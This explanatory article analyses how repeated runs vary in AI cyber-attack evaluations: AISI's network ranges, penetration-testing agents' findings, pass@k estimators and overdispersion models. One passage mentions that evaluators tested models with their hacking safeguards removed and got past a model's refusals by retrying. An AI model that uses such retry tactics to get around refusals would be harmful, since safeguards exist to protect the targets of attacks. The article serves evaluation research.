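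If these passes counted as failures, Gemma 4's overall rate would fall from 98.5% to 86%, and the average for all six models from about 93% to 80%. McGrath defends keeping the task as a test of whether agents can chain several steps, but a pass on the first turn is poor evidence of that. The other remaining token task looks for the same email address, so its high success rates may have the same problem.

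An agent that can log in as the administrator by any route is a serious problem for a shop owner, but an evaluator can't tell from that login alone whether the model can forge tokens.

Failures can be just as misleading. In one discarded task, the agents failed all 136 runs because Juice Shop doesn't have the flaw they were supposed to exploit. In another, they failed all 100 because their tool could not upload a file in the required format. More runs would only have narrowed the confidence intervals around these zero success rates. Evaluators therefore have to confirm beforehand that the attack is possible with the agent's own tools.

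### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs much longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There are no active defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

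In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten runs, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half the attack.

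AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Cooling Tower has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment.

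| Model | Range | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

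The later checkpoint succeeded twice as often on The Last Ones, but the intervals overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, so the gap could easily be due to chance. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

The later checkpoint is probably better, but the evidence for that comes mainly from elsewhere. Its success on Cooling Tower also suggests it is better, though three successes in ten runs against none in ten would not be a significant difference either (p = 0.21). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the later version is much stronger and the early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability.

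The two results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are harder to explain. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 attempts from AISI's first evaluation, but AISI's later article reports 3 in 10 without explaining the change. The Decoder, a technology news site, labels the OpenAI model in the later chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, so AISI may have tested a different version, or it may have run the same model another ten times.

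If AISI did repeat the test, chance alone could explain the change, because two ten-run tests of an agent with a true success rate of 25% would give different counts almost 80% of the time. Pooling the two results would give 5 successes in 20, with an interval of 11% to 47%. But pooling would be wrong if the models differed or if some runs appear in both totals.

These success rates also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, so AISI expects that a larger budget would have improved its results. But AISI notes in a separate cost analysis that extra budget is eventually spent on runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is following a dead end.

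Cost seems a weak reason to stop at ten runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, the 84 runs needed to compare two versions would cost about $7,000, although Mythos Preview may cost more and the runs also take staff time.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In its earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a route for the agent to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no such route, and its design had gone through a security review. To break in, an agent had to find weaknesses that the builders had missed or misjudged.

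AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the totals as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving this run out is reasonable, since the agent didn't cause it to stop and AISI disclosed it. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the interval is 74% to 100%. Counting the lost run as a failure would change it to 65% to 99%.

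Even 12 successes out of 12 don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra always breaks in. The confidence interval for its success rate is 76% to 100%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would still succeed in all 12 runs 28% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95%, AISI would need 59 successes in a row, which would cost roughly $10,000.

The difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer, however many attempts Sol had. Even two failures by Sol would give a p-value of about 0.01 against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes. More failures would be stronger evidence that Sol can't break in at all, but even after 12, its true success rate could be as high as 24%. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

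Several conditions of the test limit what the perfect scores mean:

- **Safeguards:** AISI tested the models without the protections that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. With these in place, some runs might end in a refusal, and refusals can themselves vary between runs. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's shorter tasks, AISI got past the refusal by trying again a few times.
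- **Defenders:** The network had automated security controls but no staff watching it. A security team might notice some runs and stop them while missing others, so an agent that always succeeds on this range could have mixed results on a defended network.
- **Starting access:** A setup error let the agents reach more internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. Every run had this advantage, so the confidence interval does not account for it. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from inside the network separately.

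The runs all succeeded, but they also varied in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median cost was $168, so half of its runs cost at least three times as much as the best one. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) uses the best time as its headline figure, but a typical run probably took longer.

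### How difficulty affects variation

Across these tests, the outcome usually varies most from run to run when a task is near the limit of what an agent can do. Every run fails if the task is far too hard, and nearly every run succeeds if it is well within the agent's ability.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If an agent has a success rate of p, two independent runs end differently with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an agent that succeeds half the time, 18% at a success rate of 90%, and 2% at 99%. So if the "limit of ability" means the point where an agent succeeds about half the time, it is circular to say that results vary most near that limit. The pattern is informative only if something other than the success rate, such as how long a task takes a human expert, predicts where that point lies.

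AISI's results offer some support for this. Six of its shorter, single-skill tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. It completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in only 3 or 6 runs out of 10, depending on the checkpoint. However, the extra length may not be the only reason, because The Last Ones also requires the agent to move through a network instead of solving a self-contained problem.

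Consistency on The Last Ones also differs between weaker and stronger models. The open model GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps on average, matching Claude Opus 4.5. The stronger Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed the range on some runs but not others. According to The Decoder, the later GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the whole attack.

An agent that succeeds more often can be less consistent. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint has a success rate of 30% and the later one 60%, but on the outcome consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, the earlier one scores 0.16 and the later one 0.04. Scores on this measure fall as the success rate gets closer to 50%.

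The same agent can also be consistent on two targets for opposite reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones but failed every run on Zero Energy. None of the three models had mixed results on Zero Energy, so AISI's test doesn't show how an agent behaves when it is barely able to complete that range.

### Why the change can be abrupt

A simple model helps explain how a fairly small improvement can take an agent from occasional success to nearly constant success. Suppose an agent must complete all 32 steps of an attack and has the same chance q of completing each one. Its overall success rate is then q^32.

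| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Under this model, an agent's success rate rises from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 if its chance of completing each step rises from just 96.3% to 98.4%. Small differences in skill can therefore lead to large differences in success rate when an attack has many steps.

Real attacks are less uniform, because an agent can often retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. If every step had been equally hard for the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint, its failed runs should have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they reached about 18. This suggests that some later steps were harder, although seven failed runs are too few to be sure. When failures come mostly from one or two hard steps, learning to handle those steps may improve reliability more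 than a general gain in skill would.

### Cases that fit poorly

Some results don't match the tasks' assigned difficulty. Gemma 4's lowest success rate in McGrath's test, 90%, was on viewing another customer's basket, which McGrath labels easy. It succeeded in 98% to 100% of runs on the four tasks labelled medium. On the basket task, it occasionally got stuck requesting the same basket. Qwen3-Coder also did badly on that task, usually because it kept requesting its own basket.

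The turn limit may partly explain this, because McGrath gave the agents five turns for easy tasks and ten for medium ones. An agent that wasted three turns had seven left to recover on a medium task but only two on an easy one.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63% of attempts at the easy challenges, 30% at the medium ones and 39% at the hard ones, but never solved any in the hardest group, labelled elite. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was similar across the first three groups, at 14%, 15% and 17%.

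The medium and hard labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges were for these two models. The results are averages over many challenges, so they don't show how much repeated runs of a single challenge varied. A 63% average could mean that GPT-6 Astra solved each easy challenge about 63% of the time, or that it always solved some and never solved the others.

GPT-6 Astra's results also show that a perfect score on one target is a poor guide to performance on another. It broke into AISI's hardest range on every completed run but missed more than a third of Irregular's easy challenges. The two tests use different targets and conditions. A network may offer several ways in, while a challenge based on one piece of software may offer only one.

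An agent can also be fairly reliable on each part of a task but unreliable on the whole task, as GPT-4o-mini was with the three services in Erdem's study.

An agent can vary widely in time, cost and route even on a task well within its ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's costs on Zero Energy varied by a factor of more than three, and the agent in Wang and colleagues' study took quite different routes while succeeding every time. The pattern therefore applies much more to whether an agent gets in than to how it gets in or how long that takes.

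## Do repeated runs find the same vulnerabilities?

A success rate doesn't measure whether repeated runs find the same flaws, because two runs can both break in and report different ones. Among the findings a run returns, some describe real flaws, some are false alarms, and some are duplicates.

### Scoring a list of findings

Evaluators compare each list with an answer key, which contains the flaws they know to be in the target. Three measures follow from this:

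- **Precision** is the number of distinct real flaws in the list, divided by that number plus the false alarms. Duplicates don't count either way.
- **Recall** is the share of the flaws in the answer key that the list contains.
- **Overlap** between two runs is the number of flaws that both found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. Statisticians call it Jaccard similarity.

In an invented example, an agent twice attacks a web application with 25 known flaws. The two reports share six real flaws and no false alarms.

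| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Both runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Distinct real flaws | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| False alarms | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Precision | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| Recall | 48% | 40% | 64% |

The two runs have similar scores, but their overlap is only 6/16, or 38%. Merging them raises recall a lot and lowers precision a little. Many studies combine both into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. F1 is 0.60 for the first run and 0.70 for the merged list.

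### Ethiack's protocol

Conde and colleagues measured this on three deliberately vulnerable web applications with 60, 28 and 20 known flaws (108 in total). They ran two open-source penetration-testing agents, Strix and PentAGI, with four models each, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of these nine setups attacked each application three times, starting from a fresh installation each time. The agents received only the application's address and an instruction to find and exploit every flaw. The team also edited the largest application to remove hints that it was deliberately vulnerable.

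They scored the findings as follows:

1. Security researchers write an entry for every known flaw.
2. A language model compares each finding with each entry and decides whether they describe the same flaw. At this stage a finding can match several entries, and an entry several findings.
3. An algorithm pairs findings with entries, using each at most once and making as many pairs as possible.
4. Findings in a pair count as real. Those that matched an entry but ended up without a partner count as duplicates, and those that matched nothing count as false alarms.

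To check the second step, the team compared the model's decisions with experts' verdicts on 25 real and 25 false findings. The model they chose, GPT 5.4 Mini, got about one of the 50 wrong on average. The test was fairly easy because each real finding belonged to a different entry, so the sample contained no true duplicates.

The answer key is a weaker point because it can be incomplete, and when an agent reports a real flaw that isn't in the key, the finding counts as a false alarm. *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World* (Conde, 2026) therefore recommends that experts regularly review unmatched findings and add any real ones to the key. For example, XBOW built the smallest application as a puzzle with one flag, but Ethiack's researchers have since listed 20 flaws in it.

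PentAGI writes a single long report, so the team used two further AI agents to split it into findings. Some of the differences between PentAGI's runs may come from this extra step.

### What changed when the team merged three runs

No setup found every known flaw in a single run. Claude Code had the highest F1 score, with a precision of 81%, and the differences between setups published by Conde and colleagues imply a recall of about 45%. The same calculation gives PentAGI with Claude Sonnet a precision of about 70% and a recall of 43%. Strix with the same model had a much higher precision, about 95%, but a recall of only about 26%.

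Merging the findings of three runs nearly doubled recall for Strix with Sonnet, from 26% to roughly half of the known flaws, while precision stayed high. If every flaw had had a 26% chance of being found in each run, three runs would have found 59%. The shortfall suggests that Strix kept finding the easier flaws and rarely or never found the hard ones.

Merging runs sharply reduced precision for PentAGI with Sonnet. Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* gives part of the reason. On the smallest application, 75% of the real flaws PentAGI found appeared in all three runs, compared with a far smaller share of Strix's. PentAGI's second and third runs therefore had less to add, and they brought more false alarms.

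Some of the fall in precision comes from the scoring. According to its documentation, Conde and colleagues' scoring tool combines the runs without removing repeated findings. A real flaw reported in all three runs counts once, because the answer key has one entry for it, but a false alarm reported in all three counts three times. Suppose an agent reports the same ten real flaws and the same two false alarms in every run. Each run has a precision of 10/12, or 83%, but the merged precision is 10/16, or 63%, even though the client still has only two false alarms to dismiss. This rule barely lowers the merged precision of an agent as precise as Strix, but it greatly lowers that of one like PentAGI. The published results don't show how much of PentAGI's fall would remain if repeated false alarms counted only once.

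Strix's randomness makes extra runs worthwhile, mostly because each run misses so much. Three merged runs of Strix found only slightly more of the known flaws than one run of PentAGI or Claude Code. Conde and colleagues suggest that this randomness may be an advantage when a client tests the same system repeatedly, but an agent that found the same 80% of the known flaws every time would be far more useful.

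Newer models find more vulnerabilities per run but still miss many. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* ran seven 2026 models three times each in Hackian, the testing product Ethiack sells. Claude Opus 5 had a precision of about 95% and an F1 score of about 80%, which implies that a typical run found around 70% of the known flaws. Merging its three runs raised the F1 score to about 90%, so together they must have found at least 85% of the known flaws, unless precision also rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro reported many more false alarms, and merging its runs lowered its F1 score.

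Ethiack has a commercial interest in these results, since it wrote the answer key and Hackian leads its comparison with other agents. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* admits that readers should distrust such a claim and invites them to repeat the test with the public tool. The 2026 models were scored against an updated key that Ethiack had not yet published at the time.

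### Repeated reviews of the same source code

Most studies with more repeats test source-code review, in which a model reads a program's code rather than attacking a running system. Their results may not apply to penetration testing, where an agent has to discover what the target contains and can change the target as it works.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran 300 scans of ten small JavaScript programs. The researchers all work for Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner, and they used that scanner's 44 findings as the answer key. Five configurations of Claude each scanned every program five times, for 250 scans. Snyk's scanner ran the other 50 and scored 100%, because it was graded against its own findings.

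When findings are counted separately for each configuration, the models reported 158 that matched the key, and 134 of these (85%) appeared in all five scans. They also reported 161 findings that were not in the key, of which 80 appeared in only one scan and 22 in all five.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the study used different rules for findings in the key and findings outside it. A finding matched the key if it had the right flaw type and program, regardless of file or line. Two findings outside the key counted as the same only if their type, file and line all matched. An extra flaw reported on line 40 in one scan and line 41 in the next would therefore have counted as two one-off findings.

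Consistency also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort reported 60 findings outside the key, 37 of them only once. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort reported five, all of them more than once. It also matched the same 25 reference findings in all five scans and missed the other 19 every time.

Repeated scans can report a similar number of findings without reporting the same ones. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules select suspicious places in the code and a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, judges each one. The system scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, ten times. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together, the scans reported 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in only one.

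The model judged the same 8,115 places in every scan, and almost all the variation came from it calling a place vulnerable in one scan and safe in another. Penetration-testing agents also choose where to look, so their lists can differ for that reason too. When the researchers repeated the scan ten times with OpenAI's Codex security harness, the lists overlapped much less.

Repeated runs also find different real flaws, so the false alarms among these findings may explain only some of the disagreement. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of how well models find software vulnerabilities, ran each model twice and compared only the validated findings. The overlap between the two runs ranged from 35% to 83%, depending on the model.

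### One hundred runs on the same kernel code

Happe and Cito cite Sean Heelan's 100 runs of o3 as evidence of unreliability. Heelan's account, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), also shows what the unsuccessful runs reported. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code for sharing files over a network, in which he had already found a serious memory flaw by hand. The model had no tools and could only read the code, and it was told that reporting nothing was better than raising a false alarm.

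In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times (95% interval 4% to 15%), concluded 66 times that there was no flaw, and raised 28 false alarms. These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs. Heelan describes o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement, but chance could explain the gap (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21).

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the same flaw in only one of 100 runs. In the output of the other runs, Heelan found a similar flaw that nobody had known about, which the kernel's developers have since fixed. Heelan estimates that there was about one useful report for every 50 useless ones.

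The proposed repair also varied between runs. Heelan's own proposed fix for the first flaw turned out to be inadequate. Some of o3's reports made the same mistake, while others correctly explained why that fix would fail. Someone who read only one report might have applied the inadequate fix.

### Is a finding seen once more likely to be false?

Snyk's results suggest that repeated findings are more likely to be real, since half of the findings outside the answer key were one-offs and most of those that matched it were stable. But a finding outside the key isn't necessarily false, and Tal and colleagues give an example of each kind. In one program, all 25 model scans reported a database injection in code that only prints the query and returns an empty list, without ever contacting a database. In another, all 25 scans reported an injection that is probably real and that Snyk's scanner had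 missed. Repetition therefore couldn't be used to distinguish the false finding from the probably real one.

Many real flaws also appear in only one run. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, the overlap of 35% means that 65% of the validated flaws turned up in just one of that model's two runs. Strix nearly doubled its recall at high precision, so most of the findings it added must have been real. The flaw Heelan already knew about appeared in one of the 100 runs on the longer code.

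How much a single sighting says about a finding depends on how often an agent repeats its real findings compared with its false ones. Suppose an agent can report 20 real flaws, each with a 40% chance per run, and 20 false alarms, each with a 10% chance. If the runs are independent, three of them would give these averages:

| Runs that reported the finding | Real flaws | False alarms | Share that are real |
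|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.6 | 4.9 | 64% |
| Two | 5.8 | 0.5 | 91% |
| Three | 1.3 | 0.02 | 98% |

Findings that appear in only one run are less trustworthy here, but most are still real. An owner who discarded them all would lose more than half of the real flaws the agent found. If the agent repeated false alarms as often as real findings, the number of runs that reported a finding would not help show whether it was real.

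It therefore makes sense to check repeated findings first, without discarding the rest. A penetration-testing agent can often confirm a finding by exploiting the flaw, which a model that only reads code can't do. On Pillow, findings that the model judged vulnerable more than once within a single scan appeared in all ten scans 73% of the time, compared with 16% for those it judged vulnerable only once. Repeated judgements within a scan thus predict whether a finding will recur, but the researchers did not confirm which of these findings were real.

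Nobody seems to have published counts of how many of a penetration-testing agent's real and false findings appeared in only one run, in two runs, and so on, which would answer this question directly. Conde and colleagues' tool counts how many runs found each known flaw, but it doesn't track how often each false alarm recurred.

### Estimating what every run missed

Researchers can also use the overlap between runs to estimate how many flaws no run has found. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If the second batch includes half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

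If two runs find n₁ and n₂ real flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. In the example at the start of this section, the runs found 12 and 10 flaws and shared 6. The second run found half of the first run's flaws, so its 10 flaws should be about half of all the flaws, for an estimated total of 20. Together the runs found 16, so both missed an estimated four.

Small samples make the estimate uncertain. One more shared flaw would lower it to 17, and one fewer would raise it to 24. Chapman's correction, which is common for small counts, adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result, giving 19.4 here. It also works when the runs share no flaws, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero.

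The evaluator has to remove false alarms first, because false alarms that don't recur look just like real flaws that are hard to find. If the five false alarms had stayed in the example, the lists would have had 15 and 12 entries, still with only 6 in common, and the estimate would have risen to 30.

The method also assumes that the runs are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies capture–recapture to gaps in the logs of AI agents, discusses both assumptions. If the agent in the second run can read files left over from the first, it will find the same flaws again, and the estimate will be too low. Telling the agent to avoid earlier findings would make the estimate too high.

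Unequal difficulty is harder to avoid, and it lowers the estimate. Suppose a target has 20 easy flaws, each with an 80% chance of being found in any given run, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each run finds 18 flaws and two runs share 13, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Together the two runs have found 23 flaws, so only about two seem to be missing, when 17 actually are.

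In general, the estimate is roughly N / (1 + c²), where N is the true total and c is the standard deviation of the flaws' chances of discovery divided by their average. It is therefore too low unless every flaw is equally likely to be found. A flaw that no run can find never appears on the lists, so the estimate leaves it out. High overlap between runs can mean that they found nearly all the flaws, or only that they all found the same easy ones.

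The Pillow scans show the size of this error on real data. An average scan reported 134 findings, and a second added about 32 new ones, so two scans shared about 102. From these numbers, the formula estimates a total of about 176 findings, but the ten scans together reported 243.

With more than two runs, better methods are available. *The History Is the Detector* uses Chao2, which compares the number of findings that appeared in exactly one run with the number that appeared in exactly two. If far more appeared once than twice, many others probably haven't appeared yet. For Pillow, the method gives an estimate of about 302 findings in total, so ten scans had produced only about 80% of what the system could report.

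That figure includes false alarms and covers only what this system can report. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed and patched. A typical scan reported one of them, and the ten scans together reported four. The fixed rules passed only five of the 21 to the model, so repeating the scan could not have found the other 16.

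## What do several attempts add up to?

Repeated runs can turn an occasional success into a likely one, but they can't find a flaw that the agent never looks for. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same target succeeds, and it matters most to an attacker, who needs to get in only once. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, which matters to anyone who has to rely on every run. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be right every time.

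If every run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the formulas are simple:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of breaking in at least once in five attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of breaking in all five times.

Both formulas apply only if earlier attempts leave the target unchanged, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The agent must also start each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones. Conde and colleagues suggest testing agents both with and without a record of their earlier runs, because an agent that knows what has already failed may do better than one that starts fresh each time.

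### Estimating both measures from a limited number of runs

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k and pass^k from n runs with c successes. The obvious way is to put the observed rate, c/n, into the simple formulas. The standard estimators work differently. They ask what would happen if someone picked k of the n runs at random, using each run at most once:

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
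- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. For 3 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92%, compared with 83% from the simple formula. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because only three runs succeeded and no group of five can contain only successes.

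The two methods differ because the simple formula treats the observed rate as if it were the true one. If the true rate is 30%, pass@5 is 83%. A ten-run test with two successes gives 67% by the simple formula, which is 16 points too low, and one with four gives 92%, which is 9 points too high. These errors don't cancel, so over many ten-run tests the simple formula averages 76%. For pass^5, its average is too high, at 1.1%, more than four times the true value. The standard estimators are unbiased, meaning that they average exactly the right value in both cases.

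An unbiased estimate can still be poor. If the true success rate is 30%, then 85% of ten-run tests produce fewer than five successes, which makes the unbiased estimate of pass^5 zero. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, reports the simple form of pass^k for this reason, despite its bias. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the exact variance of both unbiased estimators in a Microsoft paper, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They warn that the estimated error, like the width of the textbook confidence interval, is zero when all runs fail or all succeed.

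For a single target, it is safer to convert the confidence interval for the success rate, p, into a range for pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts. Three successes in ten attempts give a range of 11% to 60% for p, which becomes 43% to 99% for pass@5. Even if all ten attempts fail, pass@5 could still be 80%.

### Why an average rate misleads across targets

Neither formula works with a success rate averaged over several targets. For example, an agent that breaks into one server 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an average rate of 50%.

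| Five attempts | First server | Second server | True average | Predicted from the 50% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | Nearly 100% | 41% | 70% | 97% |
| All succeed | 59% | Nearly 0% | 30% | 3% |

The average rate makes retries look far more useful than they are, because four more attempts add almost nothing on the first server and aren't enough on the second. It also makes the agent look much less dependable on the first server than it is. Milletarì and Kundu therefore calculate each measure separately for each target, then average the results.

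Retries do least where the single-run rate is close to zero.

| Success rate of one run | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 20 | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 2,995 |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that how quickly retries reduce failures across a set of targets depends on how many of the targets have success rates near zero. If every target had a success rate of 50% per attempt, all five attempts would fail on about 3% of targets, and all 20 attempts would fail on almost none. If the rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, all k attempts would fail on 1/(k + 1) of targets on average, which is 17% after five attempts and 5% after 20.

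Real sets can be more polarised than that. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems, which left few where a retry could change the result. The low temperature of 0.3 probably contributed.

Measuring only pass@k with a large k can also hide real improvements. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on five groups of about 100 business tasks. The trained version's single-run success rate was 4 to 15 points higher in every group. With five attempts per task, the overall difference was no longer significant, and with 20 the two versions were almost equal. The training probably made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, without enabling it to do many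 new ones.

### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

The usual way to describe overdispersed data, in which success counts vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, is the beta-binomial model. It works in two steps:

1. Each group of runs, such as the runs on one target, gets its own success rate. The model draws that rate from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.
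2. The runs in the group then succeed or fail independently at that rate.

The average rate is p = α/(α + β). The larger the sum α + β, often written κ, the more tightly the groups' rates cluster around p, and the model approaches an ordinary binomial as κ grows. Two runs in the same group have a correlation of ρ = 1/(κ + 1), so the variance of the number of successes in n such runs is the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

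Retries help less when success rates vary from target to target (overdispersion). The table shows five attempts at a target whose own success rate is unknown, but which comes from a group with an average rate of 30%.

| κ | Correlation between runs | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (no overdispersion) | 0 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 6.8 | 0.13 | 74% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 53% | 11% |

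*PROBE* (2026) tested the beta-binomial and binomial models on the bugs that coding agents report over repeated runs, and rejected both. Agents kept finding the same core of bugs, but they also found new, rare ones. After ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had produced 7,472 distinct findings, the binomial model implied that only about 100 more remained. The only model that was not rejected assumes no fixed total number of findings.

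### Fifty flaws chosen because detection was erratic

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured overdispersion in source-code review. It comes from AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability detection. The researchers had each of 50 models look for each of 50 published vulnerabilities ten times, for a total of 25,000 runs. They report "substantial" overdispersion, with κ ≈ 6.8.

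The abstract doesn't define κ, but *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a later AISLE benchmark, defines it as the sum of the two beta parameters. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek), a companion AISLE paper, calls it a "concentration parameter", which fits that definition. If κ is that sum, the correlation between runs is about 0.13, and the number of detections in ten runs has about twice the binomial variance.

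Simecek and colleagues' formula implies that a smaller κ means runs of the same model on the same flaw agree more often than independent coin flips would. The totals therefore vary more from one flaw to the next than the binomial model predicts. Their text says that a smaller κ means less agreement, which contradicts the formula.

The value of 6.8 can't be applied to vulnerabilities in general, because the researchers chose flaws that models sometimes found and sometimes missed. An ordinary collection would also include flaws that models always find and flaws that they never find. HoF-Bench, which did not select for inconsistent detection, contains both kinds. Given the same background briefing, all ten models found the same 21 of its 95 flaws at least once in four passes, and none found 11 others. Even there, in 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed that flaw in at least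 one of its four passes.

### Does overdispersion contradict the binomial model?

The κ of 6.8 measures how far the results of many model-and-flaw pairs differ from a statistical prediction, so it doesn't contradict the rule that independent runs of one fixed configuration follow a binomial distribution. The extra variation can arise in two ways.

One possible explanation for the extra scatter is that the prediction leaves something out. The ICML study places its models and flaws on three scales and predicts a detection rate for each pair. If it predicts 50% for two pairs whose real rates are 30% and 70%, each pair's runs can be binomial around its own rate, while the counts together scatter more widely than a binomial at 50% would. With κ = 6.8, the real rates would typically be about 18 points from a prediction of 50%.

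The other explanation is that the runs are not independent. In Erdem's study, the outage made Claude's failures come in clusters. Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider's caching or gradual changes in its service could also make runs dependent on one another.

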